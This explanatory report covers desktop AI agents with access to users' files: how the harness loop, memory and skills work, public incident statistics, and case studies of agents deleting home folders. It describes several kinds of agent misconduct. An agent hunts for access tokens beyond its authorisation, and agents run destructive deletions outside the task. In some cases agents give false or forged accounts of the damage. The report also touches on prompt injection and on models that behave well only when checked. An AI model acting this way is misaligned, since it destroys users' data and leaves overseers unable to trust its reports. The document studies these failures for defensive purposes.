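# Desktop AI agents with access to a user's files: how they come to act against the user, and what limits the harm

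## What a desktop agent is and what it can reach

A desktop AI agent is a program that lets a language model act on a person's own computer. A language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in and produces text, so by itself it can explain how to tidy a folder but can't move a file. The agent lets the model read and change files, run commands and use accounts, with the rights the person has on that machine. Programmers were the first to adopt these agents, using them to write and test software. Since late 2025, developers have also been building agents for people who don't program, to sort documents, answer mail and keep a calendar.

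The permissions that make an agent useful also let it do harm. If the agent issues a wrong command, the operating system runs it as if the user had typed it.

### The loop

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt a one-line definition from the programmer Simon Willison: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model in that loop usually runs on a company's servers. On the user's computer runs the harness, the software around the model that carries out its actions and applies the permission rules. (Pirch and colleagues call this part the runtime.)

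Suppose somebody types "Sort my Downloads folder".

1. The harness gathers the text that the model will need: the request, any earlier conversation, notes from previous sessions, and a description of each available tool.
2. It sends all of this to the model. The model returns a tool call, which is one action for the harness to carry out. Here the first call is to list what is in Downloads.
3. The harness checks the call against its permission rules, perhaps shows the user a permission prompt, and runs it.
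4. It adds the result, say a list of 214 file names, to the end of the text and sends the whole thing back to the model.
5. The model returns the next call. One file has the name "scan_0042.pdf", which gives nothing away, so the call is to open it. The result is the text of an electricity bill. The following call creates a folder for bills, and the one after that moves the file there.
6. This goes on until the model returns a closing message instead of a tool call, or until the harness reaches its maximum number of rounds.

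The model receives information about the folder only as text that the harness sends back, and it never accesses the disk directly. The user may see even less, because the product's settings determine how much of the exchange appears on the screen.

Some tools do only one thing, such as move files. But desktop agents commonly also have a tool for running shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system that can do almost anything the user can do. With a one-line command, the model can move or delete all 214 files.

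The text of the electricity bill is now in the same running record as the user's request. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted material into one shared context. The electricity bill is harmless, but a downloaded file can contain a sentence written for the agent. A prompt injection occurs when the agent mistakes such text for instructions to follow.

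Sorting files by content requires this kind of reading. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft showed its assistant Copilot doing almost the same chore, moving analysts' reports from Downloads to a shared cloud folder. According to TecnoAndroid's *Copilot potrà spostare e rinominare i file del PC con un comando* (2026), none of the eight PDF files had "analyst report" in its name, and Copilot opened and read them to find out what they were.

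### What the user's account opens

Windows, macOS and Linux attach most rights to user accounts. This keeps one person out of another's files but does much less to separate a person's own programs, since a program runs under the account of the person who starts it and can generally open whatever that person can. macOS asks before a program first enters folders such as Documents or Downloads, but the answer applies to the program from then on, not just to the current task.

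An agent that someone installs to sort their Downloads folder can often read their tax returns and family photos too. Browsers encrypt saved passwords on the disk, but an agent that operates the browser has little need to decrypt them, because the browser fills them in, and sites where the user is still logged in don't require one. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists logged-in browser sessions among the main risks. The agent can also reach email, either as stored messages or in a browser tab, and whoever controls a mailbox can reset the passwords of many other accounts.

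Programs treat synchronised cloud folders, such as those of OneDrive or Dropbox, as ordinary folders. The synchronising software copies each change to a server and then to the person's other devices, so a file deleted on the laptop soon disappears from the phone too.

A desktop agent can often reach far more than its task requires. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal log of misbehaving agents. An agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which are passwords for programs. The user had not given it permission to look for tokens, but the agent could reach them because the account had access to them.

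Microsoft has started to separate the agent from the user. Windows Central's *Microsoft just revealed how Windows 11 is evolving into an agentic OS* describes a design in which the agent has its own Windows account and desktop, and the user then grants it access. Most problems with what agents can reach come from agents that run without this separation.

### Memory, skills and starting without a request

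Each model has a context window, which is the most text it can take into account at one time. Opening many files fills it up. Many harnesses then replace earlier text in the session with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer has that instruction.

The model also keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the harness saves notes on the disk and feeds them back in later. OpenClaw, the best-known agent for personal use, starts doing this right after installation. It asks what its name and style should be and what the user prefers, then saves the answers in plain text files. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of memory in such agents: working memory for the intermediate steps of a task, short-term memory for recent conversations, and long-term memory for preferences and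 accumulated knowledge.

These notes steer the model but enforce nothing. Pirch and colleagues point out that any safety rule in them works only through the model, and that later text can override it. If a user writes "never delete anything" in a memory file, the harness will still carry out a deletion if the model calls for one. Jin and colleagues warn that memory can also let an error or a planted instruction from one session affect later ones.

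A skill is an add-on of instructions or code that gives an agent a new ability, for instance a page of text on how to file household receipts. A skill generally describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses the tool calls each time it uses the skill, so the same skill can lead to different actions on different days. Pirch and colleagues call it a misconception that a skill is a fixed procedure. Some skills also include their own programs. Online marketplaces offered more than a million skills by the time Pirch and colleagues wrote, many of them from strangers.

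Finally, the loop needs a trigger. In the Downloads example this was a typed request, but it can also be an incoming message, a scheduled time, or a "heartbeat", a regular signal that wakes the agent to check for work. An agent that starts work on a schedule or in response to an event, without a new request from the user, is called a proactive agent. Microsoft's Autopilot is one. Dinheiro Vivo's *Copilot ganha ‘mãos’ no Windows e Microsoft aperta controlo financeiro dos agentes* (2026) describes it as an autonomous agent that keeps tasks going 24 hours a day. Microsoft writes in its October 2026 post *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence* that agents can act across systems "often without someone watching every step".

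OpenClaw combines all of these parts, which is why so much research on personal agents uses it. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot and was briefly called Moltbot. Jin and colleagues describe five components: a gateway, a runtime, a tool layer, skills, and stored sessions. Wang and colleagues count seven because they list the user interface and the model separately.

Suppose an OpenClaw user on a train messages the agent on WhatsApp to ask for last year's insurance letter. The gateway, which runs on the user's computer at home, checks that the sender is allowed to talk to the agent and finds the right session. The runtime assembles the text and sends it to a model, which can come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek. The tools search the disk, and the answer returns over WhatsApp, all with nobody at the computer. When people call OpenClaw "self-hosted", they are describing only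 the harness. Unless the user has set up a model on their own computer, the text of each opened file goes to the company that runs the model.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) lists what OpenClaw can do on its host: read and write files, run shell commands, call operating system functions, write and run code, and install extensions from its marketplace without help.

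### The products and their users

Self-hosted assistants like OpenClaw have the widest reach. Coding agents, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, work inside a software project but can also run shell commands. Anthropic's Claude Cowork applies the same approach to office documents and spreadsheets. Agentic browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet, act on web pages, so they mainly put the user's accounts at risk rather than the files on the disk.

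The best evidence on how agents go wrong comes from coding agents, and it only partly applies to agents on a household computer. Both kinds of agent run the same loop and use the same shell commands. But Pirch and colleagues left coding agents out of their study because the makers of those products control their tools and privileges more tightly, which suggests that results from Claude Code may make something like OpenClaw look safer than it is. The setting differs too. Anthropic lets Claude Code's auto mode edit files inside a project without a further check, reasoning that programmers can review the edits through version control, which records every change. A Downloads folder normally has no such record, so an error that a programmer could undo in a minute can make someone else lose the file.

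Claude Code used to ask the user by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that, by default on most individual and team plans, a second model called an action classifier now allows or blocks each proposed action instead of the user.

Microsoft is also building agents into Windows, though slowly. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced an experimental Copilot mode for working on local files, and Clubic's *Windows 11* (2026) reports that some members of the Windows testing programme outside the European Economic Area have had it since November 2025. In a more ambitious demonstration on 7 October 2026, the Microsoft executive Jacob Andreou told Autopilot to answer his accountant's request for tax documents, according to Infobae's *Microsoft habilitó que Copilot busque, ordene y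 envíe archivos propios* (2026). It found the files in several folders, renamed and compressed them, drafted an email with the archive attached, and waited for his approval before sending it. Users will get separate switches for letting Copilot read files and recent activity, act inside Windows, and use models on the device.

The November demonstration with the analysts' reports showed a related feature, "local file actions". Microsoft has promised it only for Copilot+ PCs, which have a dedicated AI chip, and has given no release date. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026), dated 18 November, notes that Autopilot still requires an early-access programme, an extra licence or both.

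So most Windows owners who want an agent in late 2026 have to install one from another firm. Microsoft has made this easier. *Build 2026* (2026), a Microsoft post from June, announced that OpenClaw runs natively on Windows inside a sandbox. For the Mac, Engadget's *Everything announced at Microsoft's Windows and Surface event* mentions Perplexity's Personal Computer, which is also a third-party product.

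It is hard to estimate even roughly how many people use desktop agents on their own files. The usual figure for OpenClaw is its number of stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Zheng and colleagues report over 250,000 within four months of release, and Pirch and colleagues report more than 360,000 by May 2026. Zheng and colleagues call it the most-starred project in GitHub's history, but Pirch and colleagues rank it sixth. A star is a bookmark and doesn't show that anybody installed the program. Microsoft's figure is for its management platform Agent 365, where companies had registered over 50 million agents by November 2026, according to Dinheiro Vivo. That figure counts agents at businesses and doesn't separate those that work on a desktop from those that don't.

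### What counts as acting against the user

An agent can go against its user in three grades, and the Downloads folder will do for all of them.

- **Against an explicit instruction.** The user wrote "delete nothing", and the agent deletes the duplicates.
- **Against what the user plainly wanted.** The user wrote only "tidy this up", and the agent deletes everything older than a year. No instruction forbade it, yet hardly anyone who asks for a tidy folder means that.
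- **In favour of someone else.** The agent sends a bank statement to a stranger, or moves the files to a paid storage service because the service's owner profits.

The middle grade causes the most argument because it depends on interpreting what the user meant. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a user who told OpenClaw to organise and archive old email. The agent classed many messages as expired and deleted them without checking with the user. "Archive" normally means "keep", so even if the request was vague, that would be a poor excuse for deleting the messages, as it would be for a human assistant.

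These grades describe the result for the user, not why the agent acted that way. Anthropic separately lists four causes of dangerous actions.

The first cause is overeagerness, where the model understands the user's goal but the agent pursues it further than the user would approve, as in the search for access tokens. The resulting action is called overreach because it serves the user's goal but exceeds what the user authorised. Anthropic notes that it is hard to catch because each step looks like reasonable problem-solving. The second cause is an honest mistake about the facts, such as treating a shared resource as a disposable test copy. The third is prompt injection, and the fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own.

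The causes don't correspond neatly to the grades. An honest mistake can break an explicit instruction, for example if the model takes the only copy of a photo for a duplicate and deletes it. Prompt injection usually makes the agent serve someone else. The list omits agents that work exactly as their maker designed them, where the design favours the maker or an advertiser over the user. That omission is understandable in a document about blocking dangerous commands, but users have reason to care about such agents.

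Anthropic writes of the fourth cause, "We don't currently see this in practice", and adds that it tests every model it releases for this problem. The post dates from March 2026 (gu-log (2026) summarised it on the 26th) and cites the safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. It is one company's report on its own models up to that month. It doesn't cover later models or those of other firms, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding about the agents on sale in late 2026.

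Sorting incidents by cause is also difficult. Anthropic attributes the deletions and the uploaded token in its log to overeagerness, which is the natural reading for an agent stuck on a user's task. But an agent that hunts for access tokens leaves the same list of tool calls whether it is overeager or pursuing a goal of its own, because the list doesn't record why the model acted. Anthropic answers that blocking the action is the defence for all four causes. That holds for a single command, but it helps less with deciding how far to trust the agent tomorrow. An overeager agent should improve with clearer instructions, whereas an agent with its own aims might simply behave better while someone is checking.

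## What the public reports of harm show

Public complaints about an agent usually record what it did, what the user lost and which safeguard failed, but they rarely show why the model acted as it did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing the files on people's computers.

### Where the 290 reports come from

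Of the 290 reports, 205 are GitHub issues, which are public bug reports that users file with a product's developers. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 products: Claude Code accounts for 97, Codex for 61, the code editor Cursor for 37, Google's Gemini for 32, Copilot for 28 and eight others for 35. The researchers left out cases where the user had asked for the destructive action and the agent carried it out correctly. When several reports described the same event, they kept the earliest.

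Each report has a short description and belongs to one of three classes. An incident (158 reports) involves confirmed damage. An exploit (49) is a demonstrated way to attack the agent, whether or not it harmed anyone. A weakness (83) is a flaw with no demonstrated harm, such as a permission setting that the harness ignores.

For the 207 incidents and exploits, they also recorded what the agent did to the files, where it did it, how it reacted, whether the user noticed, and whether anyone could undo the damage. They left a field blank if the report didn't include the information, so the percentages below are based on different numbers of reports.

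Zhong and colleagues don't report how often two people labelling the same report agreed. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a similar study of GitHub complaints about coding tools, does report agreement. Two trained annotators labelled test sets of 30 and 39 issues and scored 0.93 and 1.00 against the lead author on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So people can label this kind of material consistently, though that doesn't prove that Zhong and colleagues did.

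### The damage

| What the researchers recorded | Share of reports with a known answer |
|---|---|
| Unintended operation | overwriting or corrupting files 44%, deleting them 39%, leaking secrets 17% |
| Harm outside the project folder | 42% (system files 16%, home folders 13%, secrets 13%) |
| The agent's reaction | carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, acknowledged the damage and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
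| When the user noticed | at once 83%, later 10%, attack designed to stay invisible 8% |
| Recovery | easy 31%, possible with effort 29%, partial loss 17%, permanent loss 23% |

"Secrets" here means passwords, access tokens and the like.

Overwriting is more common than deletion in the public reports. Some agents replaced a file's contents with placeholder text or cut the file to zero bytes. The file keeps its name and location, so someone glancing at the folder would see nothing missing.

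A programmer usually gives the agent one project folder, and the 42% figure counts damage outside it. On a household computer, the equivalent would be an agent that is asked to tidy the Downloads folder and damages something in Documents or Pictures.

In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully undo the damage. The share is probably higher among people who don't program, because they seldom have version control, so they have to rely on a backup or a cloud service that has kept the earlier version.

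The agents that carried on regardless weren't necessarily hiding anything, since a command that deletes too much often returns no text to the model. For the 11%, Zhong and colleagues write that the agent "actively lies". Among 547 confirmed failures, Al Hasan and Biswas found 86 with an unsupported claim of having done something and 53 with forged evidence, such as a fake test log. They call these "deception" and "fabrication" but, more carefully than Zhong and colleagues, add that the words describe the output and not the model's intent. Either way, an agent's closing message is poor evidence of the state of the files.

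Nearly a quarter of the 207 cases behind all these percentages are exploits, and many of those are demonstrations by security researchers, who have more reason to show that a password can be stolen than that a spreadsheet can be damaged. These demonstrations probably account for much of the 17% for leaked secrets and the 8% for invisible attacks, so neither figure is the share of harmed users who had something stolen.

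### Which part failed

Zhong and colleagues then asked which part of the system contributed to each of the 290 reports.

The model contributed to 168. It chose a wrong action, broke a rule it had received, or followed a prompt injection.

The harness contributed to the harm in 218 reports (226 in another version of the paper). Its permission rules failed in 204 reports. In 130 of these, no rule covered the operation, or the rule was too loose or too strict. In 77, a rule applied to the harness's own file tools but not to shell commands, so an agent that couldn't open a file with those tools could open it with a shell command. In 55, the agent or an attacker got around a rule that did apply. The fallback defences failed in 60 reports, mostly because the product had no working sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach).

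The user contributed to the harm in 105 of the reported cases. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make clear what would happen.

These numbers add up to 491, or about 1.7 per report, because harm usually requires more than one failure. In one report, Codex deleted personal photos over two days. The user was running it in a fully automatic mode, the model disregarded a written rule that limited deletions to the project folder, and the harness did not block the commands. Any of the three could have prevented the deletions. The counts therefore measure how often each part was involved, not how much it was to blame.

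The harness ranks first among the causes, but its lead over the model may be smaller among the 158 incidents alone. The cause counts also include the 83 weaknesses, where nobody showed any harm. About a dozen of the 290 reports come from Codex users who complain that the program kept asking for permission, often after they had told it to stop. A few others are feature requests. Including these reports is defensible because people who tire of the prompts may switch off the protection altogether, but they add to the harness's total without involving any lost files. The researchers also built a filesystem to supply the controls they found missing, which gave them some reason to look for faults in the harness.

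Shell commands account for 65% of the damage. This result should carry over well to ordinary users, because an agent that sorts household papers commonly has the same shell tool as one that writes software.

### Why the reports give no rate

Nobody can calculate from these reports how likely an agent is to destroy something, because Zhong and colleagues had no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

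The number of people harmed is just as unclear. If one victim in a hundred posts about it, the 158 incidents represent about 16,000. If one in ten thousand does, they represent about 1.6 million. Both fractions are made up, and the reports give no basis for choosing between them. The 158 also don't include every public case. Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 GitHub issues, used three language models to narrow them to 789, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. Those failures make up 3.3% of the issues, which isn't the rate at which agents fail, because people whose agents worked well didn't file issues.

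Serious cases are also more likely to reach the public. Users post angrily about an emptied drive, and the news sometimes covers it, but they seldom report a letter in the wrong folder. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of their 547 failures high or critical, and 170 involved data loss, but we can infer little from that 60% about how severe a typical failure is. Reports also miss harm that users don't notice. Most users in the study by Zhong and colleagues noticed the damage at once, which is to be expected, because someone who never notices a leaked password has nothing to report.

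The number of reports per product can't be used to rank products by safety, because a maker that takes complaints on a public GitHub page will show up more often than one that handles them by private email. The reports are also spread unevenly over the two years. GitHub numbers issues in sequence, and about half of the Claude Code reports have numbers between 32,000 and 35,200, the last tenth of the sequence up to that point. A sample weighted so heavily toward recent complaints can't show whether the agents were getting better or worse.

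The share of public reports that involve real harm depends on who publishes them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026, and separates harm that a real party suffered from harm that somebody only showed to be possible. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks seen in the wild and accidents without an attacker, compared with five of the 285 records of responsible disclosures and research demonstrations.

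Real harm occurred in 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, but this share depended on which sources were counted. One security research site had supplied 75 of the records, none with real harm, and removing that site raised the share to 31%. Removing the ten largest sources raised it to 40%.

The same catalogue's raw figures could easily mislead someone choosing settings, because they make requiring approval look more protective than the evidence supports. Real harm appears in 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems and in only 8% of those where the agent needs approval, but 23 of the 25 approval records are disclosures or demonstrations, which hardly ever involve real harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of record types, the shares were 45% for full autonomy and 41% with approval. They warn that the approval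 group is too small for this adjustment to settle whether approval reduces harm. Approval may well help, but a permission prompt that stops a deletion seldom leads to a public report. In a rare exception among the 290 reports, a user asked Copilot to move a file, Copilot proposed deleting an entire folder, and the prompt prevented the deletion.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. The company would benefit from alarming numbers, but their main conclusion is that the numbers don't measure risk.

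### How the incident databases collect cases

General databases of AI incidents cover far more than desktop agents, and they collect cases in different ways. Two of them give different accounts of what an OpenClaw agent did in the inbox of Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says the agent "attempted to delete" her emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says it deleted hundreds of them.

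The first entry has a named human editor and rests on one Business Insider article. The event dates from 23 February 2026, and the database created the entry on 18 June. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects and classifies news reports automatically. An AI system wrote both its summary of the event and its explanation of why the event counts as an incident. Automation lets the monitor cover much more news, and the human-edited database is slower, but the two give different numbers of lost emails.

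The number of entries in an incident database doesn't show how many people were harmed, because one entry can cover many victims. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* counts the losses of several developers as a single incident. The AI Incident Database groups a later case under an earlier one, as a "variant", when both have the same causes, harms and system.

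Kumar and colleagues compared the main AI incident databases and found that none consistently required the details that matter most here, such as which tools the agent had and whether a safeguard worked. A tracker at MIT applies its own classification of causes and severity to the AI Incident Database's records, so it isn't a separate count of incidents.

### What is known about ordinary users

People who don't program barely appear in the 290 reports. Someone whose family photos disappear is more likely to ask a relative for help than to open a GitHub issue. None of the descriptions names OpenClaw, which had existed for only about four months when the collection ended. Two name Claude Cowork, one about a sandbox that wouldn't start and the other about 110 lost legal documents. A few people had used coding agents on files other than code, including one who lost years of teaching materials.

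Research on OpenClaw's users only partly fills this gap. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition--Affect--Conation Framework* (2026) surveyed people who had already used the agent about their perceptions of it and whether they intend to use it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students spent 25 to 30 minutes on five tasks with OpenClaw, using a study machine with invented tuition statements and internship letters. This setup protected the students, but it also meant that nobody could lose a real document.

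*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) draws on users' comments. One user had run OpenClaw for months and was "increasingly worried about prompt injection", which the study classes as anticipated rather than experienced harm. At least two of the quoted comments promote the same product, Run Lobster, so some of the comments may be advertising. Another commenter wrote that non-technical colleagues couldn't set up OpenClaw "without a lot of hand holding". If that is common, OpenClaw's present users are more technical than the people who will later get an agent preinstalled in Windows, and even a good survey of present users could underestimate the problems those people will have.

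## How a mistaken command destroys files

An agent that destroys files by mistake usually starts with a reasonable plan, such as deleting its own leftover files or making a backup, but then writes the wrong location into the deletion command.

On a Mac or a Linux computer, the shell command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything inside it. It doesn't ask for confirmation and, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026), it bypasses the Trash. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the contents of a user's Mac with one such command: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` (Willison, 2025). The operating system carried it out because it was a valid command. The first three items are folders in a software project, but the last, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's home folder, which holds Documents, Downloads, Pictures and nearly everything else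 the person has saved.

The shell turns shorthand for a location into a real one before it deletes anything, and the result can be a different folder from the one in the model's plan. The target can also go missing from the command. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a user's report on OpenAI's forum, describes a Codex agent that tried to delete a small temporary folder. The command passed through two Windows shells, one inside the other. The user thinks the folder's name got lost between them, which left the whole workspace as the target.

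### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions in July

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, a report on the tests and risks of a new family of models, is dated 9 July 2026. By 15 July, Ticong had collected complaints from three people about Sol, the largest model in the family.

The investor Matt Shumer wrote that Sol had deleted "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. His screenshot showed an `rm -rf` command, and he acknowledged using full-access mode, which lets the agent act without permission prompts or a sandbox. Joey Kudish reported that Sol finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had not requested. A second agent received a wrong or incomplete location and started deleting files from his home folder. Bruno Lemos lost data from a live database.

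Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, answered on X in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened under these conditions:

- The user has turned on full-access mode and runs Codex without the sandbox and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions.
- The model tries to change the variable `$HOME` in order to define a temporary folder.
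- The model "makes an honest mistake" and deletes `$HOME` instead.

`$HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to each program. It normally contains the location of the user's home folder, and many programs use it to find their settings. Programmers sometimes point it at an empty folder so that a test can't read or change the real settings. For a user called Anna, the sequence would look like this.

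1. `$HOME` starts out as `/Users/anna`.
2. The model needs a throwaway folder for a test, so it sets `$HOME` to `/tmp/test`.
3. The test runs and leaves its files in `/tmp/test`.
4. The model issues a command to delete `$HOME`. If the variable still contains the temporary location, the leftovers disappear. If it contains `/Users/anna` again, Anna's own files disappear.

Sottiaux's post doesn't explain why the variable had the wrong value at the last step. One ordinary cause is a harness that starts a fresh shell for each tool call, which resets the variable to its original value. The text of the final command is the same whether it deletes the leftovers or the home folder, so even a user who read it before it ran could easily miss the danger.

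This explanation fits some of the complaints better than others. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* connects it to Shumer's case, the loss of nearly all the files on a Mac. Kudish described one agent passing a bad location to another, which may or may not have involved `$HOME`. The database loss needs a different explanation, because in Lemos's screenshot the agent says it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Sottiaux wrote "most commonly", which allows for other causes.

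OpenAI has confirmed the fault, but not how often it occurs. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux as writing, without giving a number of sessions, that such incidents happen "extremely rarely". He also conceded that OpenAI doesn't want this behaviour even in full-access mode, though the company could have blamed users for leaving the default setting. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default runs in a sandbox that typically limits it to the current workspace.

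Some users may have been in full-access mode without choosing it. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a second-hand summary from 20 August, reports that OpenAI closed off a way of triggering full access by accident. OpenAI also made Codex check the target of a deletion before running it. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI now instructs Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, and has given the model further safety training.

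### Two home folders in August

Within a month, users of Claude models reported two more deletions of this kind.

In one case, a Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup, and it deleted the user's profile folder, then wrote "Sorry, typo." *Tom's Hardware*'s "Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup" reconstructs what probably happened. The agent was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where `/c/Users/` and `C:\Users\` are two ways of writing the same location. It had been working with the Windows form, so it mistook the Unix form for a backup in the wrong place and ran `rm -rf` on it, which deleted the real folder.

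The second case began as an attempt to make deletion safer. The developer Sebastien Guillemot was annoyed that agents left junk in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files, so he asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own subfolder and clear it afterwards. According to "Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards" in *Tom's Hardware*, the agent began a safety review of the script. Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and switched to Opus 5, then to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 ran a test that compared the deletion targets with `/tmp` and the home folder. The test and the cleanup used the same variable name, and the cleanup deleted 700 GB from the home folder, including a week's work.

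Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to an older model may have contributed. One case isn't enough to tell, because nobody knows what Fable would have done at the same step.

In both cases the agent was cleaning up after itself or checking a cleanup, as it was in the `$HOME` deletions, Kudish's case and the case of the small temporary folder on Windows. *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a forum post, describes an agent that suspected it hadn't fully cleared a build folder and then deleted files far outside it. Agents create temporary files while doing other work, so they can end up deleting files even if the user never asks them to.

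A vague request can lead an agent to delete more than the user intended. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user gave Codex full access and asked it to "clean" generated junk from a project. The user lost one small folder outside the project and blamed the prompt. Asking an agent to "clean up" a Downloads folder is just as vague.

### 614 links that looked like folders

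A command can also name the correct location and still reach files elsewhere on the disk. This happened in September 2026 to a developer who used Claude Code to repair software for analysing old stock-options data. The first ten of eleven repair jobs went well. TechRadar's "I broke something" reports that the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The last job was to rebuild a "mirror", a test copy of the working files, so the agent first had to delete the old mirror.

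The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like a folder but points to another folder on the same computer. Junctions save space because a test copy can include a large data folder without duplicating it. The safe way to delete a junction is to remove the link without changing the folder it points to.

Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* gives the clearest account of what went wrong. Claude Code wrote its own Python deletion script, with a guard against following symbolic links. A junction is a different type of link, so the guard didn't catch any of the 614 junctions. The script followed each one into the live working folders and deleted what it found.

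The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, or about 540 per second. It should have deleted only the 7,332 files in the mirror. The other 48,218, or 87% of the total, were working files. At that speed, the intended deletion would have taken about 14 seconds, so a person watching would have had no reason to worry until then. A user who then needed ten seconds to understand the problem and stop the script would have lost another 5,400 files.

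The script also deleted most of the project's local version history. Git, the version control program, still had an index of 7,221 file locations but not the files' contents. As Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out, a history on the same disk as the files isn't an independent backup.

This case is harder to prevent than the `$HOME` deletions. The script started in the right folder, and the name of each location it deleted began with the mirror's name. A check of the target's name alone would have approved the command. The check would have to follow the links to where they end to catch the error.

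Home computers have redirected folders too. Another user in the Codex thread had moved Downloads, Documents and Videos from the C: drive to a larger D: drive, then reported losing about 240 GB from the new Downloads folder and elsewhere on that drive. It isn't clear that the redirection caused the loss, but people who run out of space often move folders this way.

### When the deletion won't stop

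Some deletions last long enough for the user to step in. In October 2026, a Windows user asked Claude Code to analyse a machine-learning competition, and a helper agent decided to clear temporary files left over from the work. *CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026)* reports that a faulty command sent the deletion into the user's own files, where it removed 116 GB in about 50 minutes. (The article's headline has the programmer asking for the cleanup, but its text attributes the decision to the agent.)

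The user tried to stop it and got a message that the task had stopped successfully, but the deletion continued. A harness can mark a task as stopped while a program the task started keeps running, which may be what happened here.

Claude Code then checked for damage by looking for the main folders, such as Documents and Downloads. They were all there, so it concluded that the user had lost nothing, but the folders were empty. It should have counted the files inside. A user who only glanced at the folder names could make the same mistake.

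The CyberSec Guru, a lesser-known security site, describes a similar failure in which the agent noticed that files were vanishing and issued commands to kill the process, but the deletion ran for four minutes. The Cursor user said the whole loss took two to three seconds. How long a deletion takes depends on the number of files and the method, so a warning that appears only after it starts may be useless.

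Recovery software helps less than it once did. On an older hard disk, a deleted file's contents stay in place until something overwrites them. With a modern solid-state drive, the operating system sends a signal called TRIM that marks the space as free, and the drive can then erase it. In the four-minute case, recovery programs could still list the file names, but the contents came back as zeros. In the Codex thread, one user's recovery program found millions of deleted files and estimated that it would need to run continuously for about 18 days, with no guarantee that they would be intact.

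### Who confirmed the losses, and what came back

On the night of 6 October, Claude Opus 5.5 emptied the C: drive of Zac Cook, a US mortgage seller who automates nearly all his work. Lautier's *Claude Code vide le disque C d'un utilisateur, son NAS le sauve* reports that Cook had let Claude Code run unattended for hours with its permission prompts off. Cook blamed a badly formed command in PowerShell, a Windows shell, but Life.ru's *«Это же безумие»: Нейросеть самостоятельно удалила жёсткий диск разработчика* describes this as his preliminary guess. He recovered 98% of the files from a storage device on his home network that had been backing up the computer every night.

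Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to Cook that auto mode would almost certainly have blocked the command. That is plausible, since auto mode is designed to block destructive actions, but Cherny was guessing about his own company's product, and the command never went through its check. His reply is also not an investigation of the cause.

In the case closest to ordinary office work, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in old lecture notes and went to lunch. According to the *Tom's Hardware* article "Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus", he came back to a message saying that the agent had deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes by accident. The message described the damage accurately. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, which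 keeps deleted files for a while.

| Case (2026) | What the agent deleted | What the user recovered | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
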